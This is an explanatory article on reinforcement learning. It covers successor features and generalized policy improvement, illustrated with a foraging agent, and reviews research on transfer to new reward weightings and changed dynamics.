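Changing the weights would not help if only the spring dried up, because a lower weight for water would also make the forager undervalue the oasis. It would work if all the water became scarce at once. Barreto and colleagues suggest that a weight might reflect availability as well as desirability, which would let an agent handle some changes in the world without changing ψ.

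Barreto and colleagues also point out that the agent only has to relearn the part that has changed. This helps the forager, whose weights are still correct after the landslide. But ψ is by far the larger part, and one closed path can make the successor features inaccurate for every stored policy that used it. Carvalho and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which an agent gains efficiency by storing predictions but can answer only certain questions accurately.

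Russek and colleagues propose that an agent could keep a one-step model and recompute M from it before each decision. Its predictions would then account for the barrier at once. However, the agent would have to do much of the computation that stored predictions were supposed to save, and the new M would still describe its old policy.

### Relearning as the world drifts

An agent that has to relearn ψ might still do so efficiently. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) studied worlds that change gradually. In one, the floor of a maze became more or less slippery, so a random action sometimes replaced the one the agent chose. In another, simulated bodies had to walk or run while their mass changed every ten episodes.

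Their agent keeps several copies of the network parameters that produce ψ, linked in a chain. Only the first copy learns directly from experience. Neighbouring copies pull each other closer, and copies further along the chain change more slowly, so the agent can adapt without quickly losing what it knew. Stabilizing ψ in this way worked better than stabilizing action values when the changes in mass were moderate or severe, but worse when they were mild. Resetting part of the network, a popular remedy for agents that have stopped adapting, did worse than either method.

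In the main experiments, the mass kept returning to similar values, which favours an agent that forgets slowly. But stabilizing ψ also helped when the drift did not repeat, so it seems better to correct an outdated ψ than to discard it. These agents never stop learning, however, and Chua and colleagues don't test whether an agent can act well immediately after a change.

### Working out the dynamics from a short look around

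An agent could act well without relearning if it had trained under many different dynamics and could recognize which ones it was in. Researchers have tried this with *forward-backward representations*, a relative of successor features in which the agent also learns the features. A network B turns each state into a list of features. Another network, F, takes a state, an action and a description z of a policy, and its output serves roughly as ψ for those features. To get z for a new reward, the agent multiplies each state's reward by that state's features from B and averages the results over the states in its data. It then takes the action with the highest F·z. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses a method from this family to control humanoid robots.

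Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, showed that ordinary training on several dynamics at once doesn't work. In one of their grids, the positions of the doors vary between layouts. F has no input that distinguishes the layouts, so it learns an average of the futures they lead to. The resulting policy is not the best one for any layout, even those it was trained on.

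They added the missing input, a vector that describes the dynamics of the new environment. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes this vector from a stretch of random exploration without rewards. They call this version Belief-FB. Rotation-FB also trains F on policy descriptions close to this vector, so that policies for different dynamics don't get mixed up. In the table, each arrow goes from the score on dynamics the agent had trained on to the score on dynamics it hadn't.

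| Method | Point moving through random mazes | Ant-like robot in wind | OGBench Scene, varying friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward-backward | 0.20 → 0.10 | 390 → 250 | 0.40 → 0.20 |
| With a label for each training environment | 0.92 → 0.08 | 780 → 50 | 0.95 → 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76 → 0.45 | 680 → 550 | 0.60 → 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 → 0.55 | 740 → 640 | 0.70 → 0.55 |

In the second row, an agent that receives a label for each environment does best in training but fails almost completely elsewhere, because it has learned nothing about what a new label means. An agent that infers the dynamics from experience loses much less performance outside training. The friction test required extrapolation, since training covered friction from 0.4 to 1.0 and testing covered 0.1 to 0.3, though the dynamics were of a familiar kind.

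The agent needs some experience of the new environment before it can do any of this. Performance was poor when exploration was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps, and Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that random wandering may not reveal enough in a more complex world. They also tested only a narrow set of changes. A forager using this method would need to have trained in worlds with and without landslides, and it would have to come across a new landslide before it could allow for it.

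### Separate weights for the dynamics

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, treat the dynamics in the same way as Barreto and colleagues treated rewards. They assume that every transition probability is a weighted sum of known dynamics features, with weights p. In place of the list ψ, the agent learns a table τ with a row for each dynamics feature and a column for each reward feature, and computes

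Q = pᵀ τ w

where pᵀ is p written as a row. When its needs change, the agent puts in a new w, and when the world changes, it puts in a new p.

The formula gives exact values for the whole future when w changes, but when p changes it is exact only for the first transition, because τ still reflects the dynamics it was learned under. Suppose the forager learned τ for its oasis policy when the path was always open. Now each of the two stretches is passable only half the time, and the trip otherwise ends with nothing. If food and water count equally, going Ahead from J is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 14 = 3.15, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 14 = 6.3 because it uses the new odds for the first stretch and the old odds for the second.

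To limit this error, τ also takes as input the dynamics to assume for later steps. If these match the real ones, only the network's inaccuracy remains. For cases where they don't match, Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound on how much the agent can lose when it chooses among several stored policies. One term depends on the stored dynamics furthest from the real ones, because any stored policy might determine the action. With γ = 0.9, this term alone exceeds the largest possible difference between two policies unless the transition probabilities differ by less than about 0.01 in total. The theorem therefore guarantees little under large changes such as a landslide, and the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

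The test used a three-by-four grid with one blocked square, an exit worth +1 and an exit worth −1. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent sometimes slips sideways. Training used four settings, combining a probability of 0.65 or 0.95 of moving as intended with a step penalty of 0.02 or 0.2. Testing covered 620 combinations of these two values. The comparison method, a universal successor features approximator, is a network that takes a description of the policy as input but has no input for the dynamics.

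| Method | Training settings | Mean error in Q | States with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 4 | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features approximator | the same 4 | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust version, only rewards varied in training | 2 | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust version, only dynamics varied in training | 2 | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, since the last two methods trained on fewer settings. The approximator was most accurate when the probability of moving as intended was slightly below 0.8, close to the average of the two values it had trained on. Like the ordinary forward-backward agent, it had learned a compromise between its training worlds. The version in the last row estimated values least accurately but made the second-best choices, because an agent can misjudge how much every action is worth and still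 rank the actions correctly.

In these tests the researchers gave the agent the true w and p, and about 95% of the test settings lay within the range of the training settings, so the results mostly show interpolation, in both dynamics and rewards. In a further experiment the agents had to estimate the weights. The robust version adapted within 50 steps in every new environment, but the approximator did so only in some. However, the researchers never tested a blocked path, and they supplied the dynamics features in advance. To cope with the landslide in this way, the forager would need to have a dynamics feature for a blocked path to the oasis before the landslide happened.

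## Generalized policy improvement: combining learned behaviours action by action

The forager can value its old behaviours under any weights, but it still needs a rule for choosing actions. Under generalized policy improvement (GPI), the agent considers each action in its current state together with each *base policy*, meaning a behaviour it has already learned and stored with its successor features. It values each pair as if it took the action once and followed the base policy from then on. It then takes the action from the best pair:

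π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^{π_i}(s, a) · w

The index i ranges over the base policies, and argmax_a means the action with the highest value. The weights w are those of the current task, even for policies the agent learned for other tasks. With two base policies and three actions, the forager compares six numbers at every step.

GPI can use any method of valuing the old policies on the new task, not just successor features, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out. But Barreto and colleagues note that the effort of evaluating old and possibly mediocre policies could instead go into producing a series of better and better new ones. They argue that successor features make the evaluation worthwhile because it takes very little computation once the agent knows w. GPI remains the main way of reusing old policies in recent work such as *Full-Gradient Successor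 Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### The guarantee

Barreto and colleagues proved that the new policy is at least as good as every base policy, from every state. Their theorem also allows for inaccurate values. If every estimated action value is within ε of the true one, then for every state s and action a

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

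With exact values, ε = 0 and the last term disappears. The proof then resembles the one for ordinary policy improvement. Write Q_max(s, a) for the highest value of action a under any base policy. Suppose the agent takes action a, gets reward r and arrives in state s′. The GPI action at s′ has a Q_max at least as high as the value of continuing with any base policy π_i, because π_i's own choice was among the actions the agent compared. So

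E[ r + γ Q_max(s′, π(s′)) ] ≥ E[ r + γ Q^{π_i}(s′, π_i(s′)) ] = Q^{π_i}(s, a)

This is true for every base policy. If we repeat the argument at every later state, as in the ordinary proof, the left side becomes Q^π(s, a).

The error term can be large. If two estimates are each off by ε, the agent may prefer an action that is really 2ε worse, and it may make such a mistake at every step, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the error term is 20ε. The forager can lose at most 3.8ε because its trips end after two moves, but this limit approaches 20ε as trips get longer. The error term is the same as in ordinary policy improvement, so using several policies doesn't weaken the guarantee.

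Taking a maximum makes overestimates more dangerous than underestimates. Suppose food and water count equally, with w = (0.5, 0.5), and the forager is at the clearing C. Its record for the food policy wrongly lists 5 units of water as well as 10 of food at the berry patch, so going Left appears to be worth 7.5. Its record for the water policy has the correct value of 5 for the same move, but the forager uses the higher number and passes up the oasis, which is worth 7. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues kept updating the successor features of whichever policy gave the highest value, so an overestimate that affected behaviour would not last indefinitely.

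### How the new policy can beat all the old ones

The theorem guarantees only that GPI does no worse than the base policies. GPI can do better because the agent picks the best base policy separately in each state, and the best one may differ from state to state.

On a second map, trips start from one of two camps. The north camp has 10 units of food two moves to the west and 2 units of water two moves to the east. The south camp has 2 units of food two moves to the west and 10 units of water two moves to the east. The food policy always heads west and the water policy always heads east. With w = (0.5, 0.5), the food policy is worth 4.5 from the north camp and 0.9 from the south camp, and the water policy has these values reversed. Under GPI, the forager heads west from the north camp and east from the south camp, so it gets 4.5 from both. If trips start equally often from each camp, either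 base policy alone averages 2.7.

Barreto and colleagues note that GPI is strictly better than all the base policies whenever no single one of them has the highest value everywhere. If one does, GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement on that policy, which can still produce a new behaviour, as it does on the forager's original map.

### What the forager does at the clearing and at the junction

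At C, with w = (0.5, 0.5), Left is worth 5, Right 5 and Ahead 7 under both base policies. The forager therefore goes to the oasis, where neither base policy would ever take it. It needs no new experience to do this, and either policy alone would have been enough, since the values are the same under both.

At the junction J, Left and Right are each worth 5. Going Ahead and then following either base policy is worth 4.5, because the forager reaches the berry patch or the spring one move later. So the forager turns left or right and gets 5, although the route to the oasis is worth 6.3.

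The two results differ because GPI looks one action ahead and then assumes an old behaviour, and the oasis is two unfamiliar actions from J. The forager values going Ahead as if it would follow an old behaviour from C, but if a gust of wind blew it from J to C, it would apply GPI again and walk on to the oasis. Going Ahead from J is therefore worth 6.3 to a forager that uses GPI, but the forager values it at 4.5. The theorem is still correct, because it only guarantees a value of at least 4.5.

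*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example. A traveller arrives in a city and knows which place has the best coffee and which has the best food. Five other places offer both in various proportions, but the traveller has to look around before going to any of them, which carries a small penalty. For someone who wants coffee and food equally, the most balanced of the five is worth about 1.4 times as much as the best coffee place or the best food place, before subtracting the penalty. An agent using GPI with a coffee policy and a food policy never looks around, because both policies would go straight to their usual place afterwards, so it would incur the penalty for no benefit.

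The forager could find the oasis route by learning the successor features of its new policy and improving again. Under the new policy, going Ahead from J has ψ = (6.3, 6.3), which is worth 6.3, more than turning left or right. The new policy is at least as good as the old ones everywhere, so the old ones would be redundant for this task and the second round would be ordinary policy improvement.

The forager might not need much learning to change its choice. Suppose it starts from the food policy's estimate of (9, 0) for going Ahead from J, and moves it halfway towards (6.3, 6.3) after one trip to the clearing. The new estimate is (7.65, 3.15), which is worth 5.4, enough to change the choice. But the forager never makes that trip under GPI, so it has to explore at random or learn from an earlier visit. Either way, it is learning a new behaviour and no longer acting zero-shot. If a goal requires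 several unfamiliar moves in a row, each additional move can require another round of learning. The alternative is to store more useful base policies beforehand.

### Choosing one policy for the whole task

GPI differs from picking the best stored policy for a new task and sticking to it, because it compares the policies again before each action. Barreto and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work by Mehta and others, in which the agent chooses one policy at the outset. On the map with two camps, such an agent does badly from one camp whichever policy it picks. It would do better if it chose again at the start of each trip, but from C on the original map it would still go to the berry patch or the spring and get 5, because no stored policy leads to the oasis.

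Barreto and colleagues also ran a relevant experiment, in which an agent moved through four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on its way to a goal. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and set new rewards for three classes of object. One of the comparison methods, *probabilistic policy reuse*, picks one policy to draw on for each episode and favours those that have scored well. The agent with GPI earned more than twice as much reward on average as the agent using this method. Combining policies probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the comparison agent had to try its old policies to discover how good they were, while the GPI agent could calculate this from the weights. Both agents also kept learning during each task.

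### A network that takes the goal as input

An agent could instead train one neural network on many goals and rely on it to generalize to new ones. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) presents networks that take both a state and a goal as input. If the goal is a set of weights w, the network can estimate Q*(s, a, w), the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving optimally for w. This would remove the one-action limit, because the estimate is no longer based on following an old behaviour after the first action. However, the network has to extrapolate the value of a behaviour that the agent may never have carried out.

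According to Borsa and colleagues, the guess depends on an assumption that values change smoothly as the weights change. The forager shows how this can mislead. For both of its training tasks, w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the correct value of going Ahead from J is 9. A network that drew a straight line between them would also give 9 for w = (0.5, 0.5), but the true value is 6.3. The forager would go Ahead and reach the oasis, but it would also go Ahead if there were no oasis, because the correct values at J for the two training tasks would be the same. A real network might bend the line up or down, but those values would not determine which.

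GPI does not need this assumption and works even if the agent stores its successor features in a plain table. But each stored ψ describes only its own policy, even when the best behaviour changes with the weights in a regular way. Di Ventura and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using GPI on a larger scale.

Borsa and colleagues combined the two approaches in a network that estimates ψ(s, a, z), where z is the set of weights for which a policy is optimal. The agent can value that policy under any other weights w by computing ψ(s, a, z) · w. To choose an action, it applies GPI to a list of candidate policies. If the list contains only the policy for the new weights, so that z = w, the method amounts to a universal value function. If it contains the policies for the training tasks, the method is ordinary GPI. The list can also include both kinds of policy, or any others.

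The network can learn about policies that the agent never follows, because the features φ observed at each step are enough to compute the reward under any weights. A forager that had only sought food or water, but had sometimes wandered to the oasis, could therefore work out what a forager with equal needs should do at C, then carry the result back to J. In the city example, Borsa and colleagues trained their agent only on "coffee" and "food", but had it learn policies for random mixtures of the two at the same time. The agent soon came close to the best behaviour on new mixtures.

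In a more complex test, the agent collected TVs, balls, hats and balloons in a three-dimensional room, which it saw from a first-person view. It trained on four tasks, each of which rewarded one type of object, and was then tested on new weightings without further learning. GPI over the four training policies did better than using only the network's policy for the new weights. Adding that policy to the other four sometimes reduced performance, especially when some objects had negative rewards. The researchers think this was probably because the network was less accurate for the added policy, and an error in the estimates for any one policy can determine the action. When they trained the network on a wider range of policies, using only its policy for the new weights worked almost as well as GPI.

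So neither approach is better in general. A few well-learned policies seem to be enough in the room, whereas in the city the best place is different for almost every mixture of preferences.

### Adding up the scores of separate drives

An agent could also have a separate learner, or *module*, for each drive. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies a design in which each module scores every action by its own reward, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest total. If each module has learned what is best for its own drive alone, this total adds the food the agent would get by pursuing food to the water it would get by pursuing water. GPI does the calculation in a different order. It adds up the food and water the agent would get under each policy separately, then takes the action with the best total.

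With equal weights of 0.5, the GPI value of going Ahead from J is 4.5. Adding the modules' scores instead gives 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, because the total counts both the food from going Left at C and the water from going Right.

The inflated score happens to lead the forager the right way, because at C the modules' scores add up to 7 for the oasis and 5 for each of the other two sites. But if the oasis held only 1 unit of food and 1 of water, the total for going Ahead from J would still be 9. The forager would walk to C, find nothing better there than the berry patch or the spring, and end up with 4.5 when it could have had 5.

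| Method, starting from J with w = (0.5, 0.5) | Return if the oasis holds (7, 7) | Return if the oasis holds (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPI with the food and water policies | 5 | 5 |
| Adding separately learned scores | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Best possible behaviour | 6.3 | 5 |

The agent can lose much more than half a unit. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, describe places they call attractors, where the goals pull equally hard in different directions and the agent never leaves. If the forager could also stand still, it would do so at C even with the full oasis in reach. Each module expects to get its 10 units on the next move, so waiting has a total score of 9 and the oasis only 7. The scores are the same on every later move, so the forager waits for ever. Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't decide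 between food and water, though the forager is stuck because it overestimates the value of waiting, not because its options are tied. They prove that attractors can't occur if no action is ever worse for any module than losing a turn. Navigation tasks rarely meet this condition, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

GPI with exact values rules out this kind of paralysis, because the agent compares only the values of behaviours it could carry out. Waiting at C and then following the food policy is worth 4.5, so the forager goes to the oasis.

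In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues observed the problem in a trained agent that stood directly below a treasure that would have ended the episode, but kept walking into a wall. They looked at the separate scores and found that the agent expected to get some gold as well as the treasure if it delayed taking the treasure.

Even so, adding up scores can work well. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022). In a grid with four resources, an agent had to keep four steadily falling internal levels near a target of 5. They compared a single network that learned from one combined reward with four smaller networks, one for each level, whose scores they added. Both designs had about the same number of adjustable parameters. The modular agent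 reached stable levels sooner, and with almost no random exploration it did at least as well as the best single-network agents. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover. In later simulations, reported in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), modular agents also coped well as the number of needs grew.

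Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another, because the most pressing need takes the agent to places the other modules would not have chosen. Overestimation may have a similar benefit. The score of 9 sends the forager to the clearing, a trip that GPI never recommends but that the forager would have to make to learn about the oasis. But a poor choice also does less harm in their grid. Using one resource doesn't end the episode, so the agent can attend to a neglected need later, and with a discount factor of 0.5 each module gives little weight to distant rewards that it may not get. These agents also learned throughout, so the results don't show how well summed scores would do on a new weighting without further learning.

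Dulberg and colleagues present the modular design partly as a response to doubts that the brain uses a common currency. But the arbitrator can add a food score to a water score only if both are already on the same scale.

The overestimates disappear if each module learns the value, for its own drive, of what the whole agent will do next. Russell and Zimdars found that the combined policy is then the best one overall, and Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that a version of Q-learning with this change also converges to the correct scores when the agent stores them in a table. At J, the food module would predict 6.3 units of food from the oasis instead of 9 from the berry patch, and the total for going Ahead would be the correct 6.3. But the agent's choice at C depends on the weights. If food comes to count three times as much as water, the forager should turn left at C, so both modules have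 to relearn their scores for going Ahead from J. The successor features of a fixed base policy stay correct when the weights change.

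## How well it works on weightings never trained on

The guarantee for GPI compares the new policy only with the old ones. If all the old policies are bad at a new task, a policy that beats them may still be far from the best one. Barreto and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which limits how much an agent can lose by using GPI instead of the best policy for its task.

### A limit on the loss

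Suppose each base policy is optimal for its own task, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the agent now faces a task with weights w. Then for every state and action

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Q* is the best possible value on the new task, and Q^π is the value under GPI. φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector any step can produce. ‖w − w_j‖ is the straight-line distance between the new weights and those of trained task j, and the minimum is the distance to the nearest trained task. As before, ε is the largest error in any estimated action value.

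To prove this, we can first consider an agent that follows the old policy for the nearest trained task, without GPI. If the rewards of the two tasks never differ by more than δ on any step, the best returns on the two tasks differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of a difference of δ on every step. The old policy's return also changes by at most this amount between the tasks. So on the new task, the old policy falls short of the best return by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), and δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the weights. GPI is at least as good as the old policy, apart from the error term, so the same limit applies to it.

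This proof doesn't use GPI's ability to combine policies. With exact values, an agent that always followed the nearest old policy would have the same guarantee.

For the forager with w = (0.5, 0.5), φ_max is 10, the length of (10, 0), and the new weights are a distance of about 0.71 from both (1, 0) and (0, 1). With γ = 0.9 and exact values, the limit on its loss is 20 × 10 × 0.71, or about 141. But all returns in this world are between 0 and 7 under these weights, so the forager could not lose more than 7 under any policy. Its actual loss at J is 1.3, because it gets 5 and the best route is worth 6.3.

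We can easily tighten this limit. The factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for trips that never end, but the forager's trips last at most two moves, so we can replace 10 with 1.9. The rewards of the old and new tasks differ by at most 5 on any step, so we can also replace 7.1 with 5. These corrections lower the limit to 19. This is still more than the forager could lose, because the proof has to assume that the rewards differ by the maximum on every step, always to the agent's disadvantage.

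The table applies the original formula to four new tasks.

| New weights (food, water) | Kind of task | Limit on the loss | Best return from J | Return with GPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | interpolation | 141 | 6.3 | 5 |
| (1, 0.5) | interpolation | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| (1, −1) | extrapolation | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | extrapolation | 316 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The only task on which the forager loses anything has a lower limit than either extrapolation task. GPI finds the best behaviour from J for every extrapolation task in this world. When food and water are both harmful, for example, the forager goes Ahead to put off the loss. It loses only when food and water are both wanted and neither counts more than about 1.7 times as much as the other. Difficulty here depends on whether the best behaviour needs two unfamiliar actions in a row, and distance from the training weights is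 a poor guide to it.

The theorem guarantees that a small enough change in the weights causes only a small loss, even if it changes which behaviour is best. But it guarantees the forager a loss below 1 only when the new weights are within 0.005 of those of a trained task. The forager actually loses nothing at J until water counts about 0.6 times as much as food.

Barreto and colleagues suggest that an agent could use the theorem to build a library of skills by training on enough tasks that any new task is close to one it has already learned. The forager would need about 140 policies to guarantee a loss below 1 on every mixture between "only food" and "only water", although it has only three places to go. Barreto and colleagues also point out that the distance between tasks depends on the choice of features. If the forager measured water in smaller units, the distance between the same two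 tasks would change.

Borsa and colleagues restate the limit to separate the distance to the nearest policy from the errors in the successor features. Adding a policy to the list can only reduce the distance, but the error term depends on the worst estimate in the list, so a badly learned policy can raise the limit even if its weights exactly match the new task. This fits their results in the three-dimensional room, where adding the network's own policy for the new weights sometimes made the agent perform worse.

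### What the early experiments gave their agents

The theorem guarantees almost nothing for tasks far from the training weights, so the evidence must come from experiments. Early experiments vary widely in how much the agent had to work out for itself.

| Experiment | Reward features | Weights of the new task | Learning on the new task | Kind of new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 2017 | given in one version, learned in another | estimated from rewards | yes, throughout | extrapolation at first, later mostly interpolation |
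| Simulated arm, 2017 | given | given | none | extrapolation |
| First-person room, 2018 | learned from old rewards | estimated from rewards | only the weights, in one version | both |
| First-person room, Borsa and colleagues | given | given | none | both |

For each of the 250 tasks in the four-room study, Barreto and colleagues drew the rewards for the three classes of object at random between −1 and 1. Reaching the goal was always worth 1. Averaged over 30 runs, the agent with GPI earned more than twice as much reward as probabilistic policy reuse, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning that started afresh on each task.

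The goal's weight never changed, so a new task was interpolation only if its three object rewards lay inside the solid whose corners are the earlier tasks' rewards. This can't happen for the first few tasks, but it becomes common as tasks accumulate, so the average return mixes interpolation with extrapolation. The average also includes the effect of everything the agent learned during each task, and the agent was told when the task had changed. The study is good evidence that old policies help an agent do well on a stream of new tasks, but it doesn't show how well GPI works on its own, before any further learning.

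Surprisingly, the versions of the agent that had to learn their features from data Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks seemed to reach good performance sooner than the version with exact features. The researchers suggest this may be because an exact feature is zero except when the agent touches an object or the goal, while the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent more to learn from.

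The second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a zero-shot test. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 targets but trained on only four of them. The features were the negative distances to the 12 targets, and each task put a weight of 1 on one target and 0 on the rest. An untrained target is therefore extrapolation, even if it lies physically between two trained ones, because no mixture of the four training tasks puts any weight on it.

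The comparison agent was DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, with the target's coordinates as an extra input. The agent with successor features came close to the best return on each training target soon after starting to practise on it. While it practised one target, its performance improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on.

The agent's features helped it a lot, though, because they included its distance to each of the 12 targets from the start of training. While it practised reaching one target, it also learned how each behaviour changed its distance to the others. No training reward depended on the eight test targets, but the designers had to know where those targets were before training began.

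### From positive to negative rewards

In 2018, Barreto and colleagues moved to a much harder setting and gave the agent less information. It saw a room only as a stream of small images from its own viewpoint. The room held five TVs, five balls, five hats and five balloons, and whenever the agent picked one up, another of the same type appeared elsewhere. Each episode lasted a minute. The agent learned to predict the rewards of its training tasks, used those predictions as its features, and estimated the weights of each new task by regression.

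None of the training tasks had a negative reward, but some of the test tasks did, such as one in which TVs were worth 1 and balls −1. These tasks required extrapolation, since adding positive weights never gives a negative one. The agent still did well on them, in some cases considerably better than the alternatives.

GPI can produce avoidance from policies trained only to seek, because successor features include side effects. While learning to seek TVs, the agent also learned how many balls it would pick up on the way. Suppose a ball lies between the agent and a TV, and picking up a ball is now worth −1. Walking straight ahead loses value, but stepping to the side and then following the old TV-seeking policy may lead to the same TV without touching the ball. The agent repeats this comparison before every action, so it can steer around the ball even though it never practised avoiding anything.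 Producing seeking from avoidance is less promising, since an agent trained only to avoid objects might just have learned to stand still.

The comparison agents had the same network design but learned each test task by Q-learning. One kept the image processing it had learned in training, one could adjust it, and one started from scratch. The agent using only GPI performed well almost immediately, while the others improved slowly. They eventually matched or overtook it on some tasks, so its policies for those tasks were not the best. A version that started from GPI and then learned a specialized policy did best on almost all the tests.

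"Almost at once" here means quickly compared with the hundreds of millions of steps that learning takes in this environment. The researchers note that the time the agent needed to estimate the weights is barely visible on that scale, but it could still be a long time for an animal.

Borsa and colleagues removed this uncertainty in their similar room by giving the agent both the features and the weights and stopping all learning before the tests, which again included negative rewards. They compared their agent with two networks that took the weights as input but had no built-in assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features. All the agents did quite well on the new tasks, but those with successor features did considerably better than the other two. An ordinary network can therefore generalize to new weights to some extent, but it helps to build in how the weights affect the reward.

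Their city example shows the opposite pattern. They tested 50 mixtures of coffee and food, evenly spaced between "only coffee" and "only food", so every test was interpolation. The GPI agent was suboptimal on most mixtures, even though they gave it the exact successor features of its two policies, so its failures can't be due to poor learning. In the room, the agent can usually improve on its old policies with small changes of direction, one at a time. In the city, reaching the best places requires a first step with a penalty that following any of the old policies afterward doesn't make up for.

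### How much learning errors cost

More recent work has examined both sources of loss in the theorem, errors in the successor features and distance from the trained weights. The 2026 paper *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* indicates how much the errors can reduce performance, because it tested agents on the tasks they had trained on. The distance to the nearest trained weights is then zero, so GPI would lose nothing if the policies and successor features were learned perfectly.

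The standard way to learn successor features moves each prediction towards a target that contains another prediction, and treats that target as fixed. The paper's method adjusts both predictions to reduce the mismatch between them. The table gives each method's average return per episode over three runs, after training on all the tasks. Agents trained with either method chose their actions by GPI.

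| Environment | Standard learning | Full-gradient learning |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with four rooms, 6 tasks | 0.41 | 3.38 |
| Two-jointed arm, 4 targets | 38.68 | 71.71 |

With the new method, the remaining mismatch was 46 times smaller in the four rooms and 22 times smaller for the arm. In three mazes, where the mismatch was only five to seven times smaller, returns rose by 24% to 39%. Three runs is a small number, but the differences in the table are large. An agent with the standard method would presumably carry the same errors over to new weights, so a poor score on a new task may only mean that the agent learned its old behaviours badly, not that recombination failed.

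### Adding a learner that chooses the weights

*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) contains the most relevant recent test on new weights. It builds on the option keyboard, in which a second learner chooses the weights used in GPI and can change them from state to state. In this version, the second learner receives the task's true weights as input and trains on a range of tasks beforehand. It can then act on a new weighting without further learning.

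Giving GPI weights other than the true ones can help, as the forager shows. With equal true weights, GPI turns left or right at J and misses the oasis. Suppose the second learner instead supplies −0.7 for both food and water at J. Going Left or Right now appears to be worth −7 and going Ahead −6.3, so the forager goes Ahead. At C the second learner supplies +0.7 for both, and the forager walks on to the oasis, getting the full 6.3 with only its two original policies. The second learner must first discover by trial and error that negative weights at J lead to more reward, but it can then get around GPI's one-action limit.

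Alegre and colleagues compared their method with one that also selects its training tasks carefully but combines the resulting policies by GPI alone. They gave both methods the same number of environment steps for each new base policy, though their own had to spend half of them on the second learner. They ran each method 15 times and tested it on evenly spaced weightings.

In an environment where a cart collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel, the option keyboard came close to the best performance with only two or three base policies. It again did better than GPI alone in an environment where a car on a busy motorway has to balance speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding lane changes.

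The most informative test used a robot arm that moves a block on a table. Each feature was the negative distance from the block to one of several target locations, and the researchers varied the number of targets from two to eight. The advantage over GPI alone grew as they added targets. More targets make the problem harder for GPI alone because they can be weighted in many more ways, and a few old policies cover a smaller share of the good compromises.

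The second learner can also make up for some errors in the successor features, since it learns from the results of the actions that GPI takes. If a faulty estimate leads to a bad action under the true weights, the learner can supply other weights that lead to a better one.

The designers supplied the features in all these environments, and the agent received the weights of each test task. The scores are relative to the lowest and highest returns observed on each task, so a policy that scores near the top may not be optimal.

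All the test weights were zero or positive and added up to 1, so the tests were interpolation for any agent that had already trained on each feature separately. For an agent that had not, some tests were extrapolation, but no weight changed sign. For example, the cart had to weigh ore against fuel in new proportions, but it never had to start avoiding ore. The first-person rooms of 2018 and 2019 are still better evidence than these newer tests of how agents handle sign changes.

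## Which behaviours must be learned first

A second learner that changes the weights can perform better than plain GPI with the same stored policies, but both depend on which policies are stored. An agent that must be ready for any weighting therefore has to choose what to practise. The forager practised each goal separately, which is a poor choice even though it seems natural.

### Expressing a goal and acting on it

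To do well on a new task, an agent needs features that can express the reward and stored policies that GPI can build on. In their 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent can have suitable features without having useful policies. Suppose every positive reward in the training tasks for their first-person room had been negative. These negated rewards would still work as features for exactly the same tasks, because a negative weight restores their original sign. But the best policy in every training task would be to stand still, so the agent would not learn policies that GPI could build on.

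If an agent has only learned to stand still, GPI can do very little with that policy. The agent values each action as if it would stand still afterwards, so only objects one step away look worth taking. It would pick up whatever was next to it and then stop.

The researchers also tested roughly the opposite case, where the behaviours are adequate but the features are not. They retrained the agent on four tasks in which two of the four types of object always had the same reward as each other, so no weighted sum of the old rewards could give those two types different rewards. They then tested it on tasks where the two types had different rewards. The agent did worse in some cases, but generally not by much.

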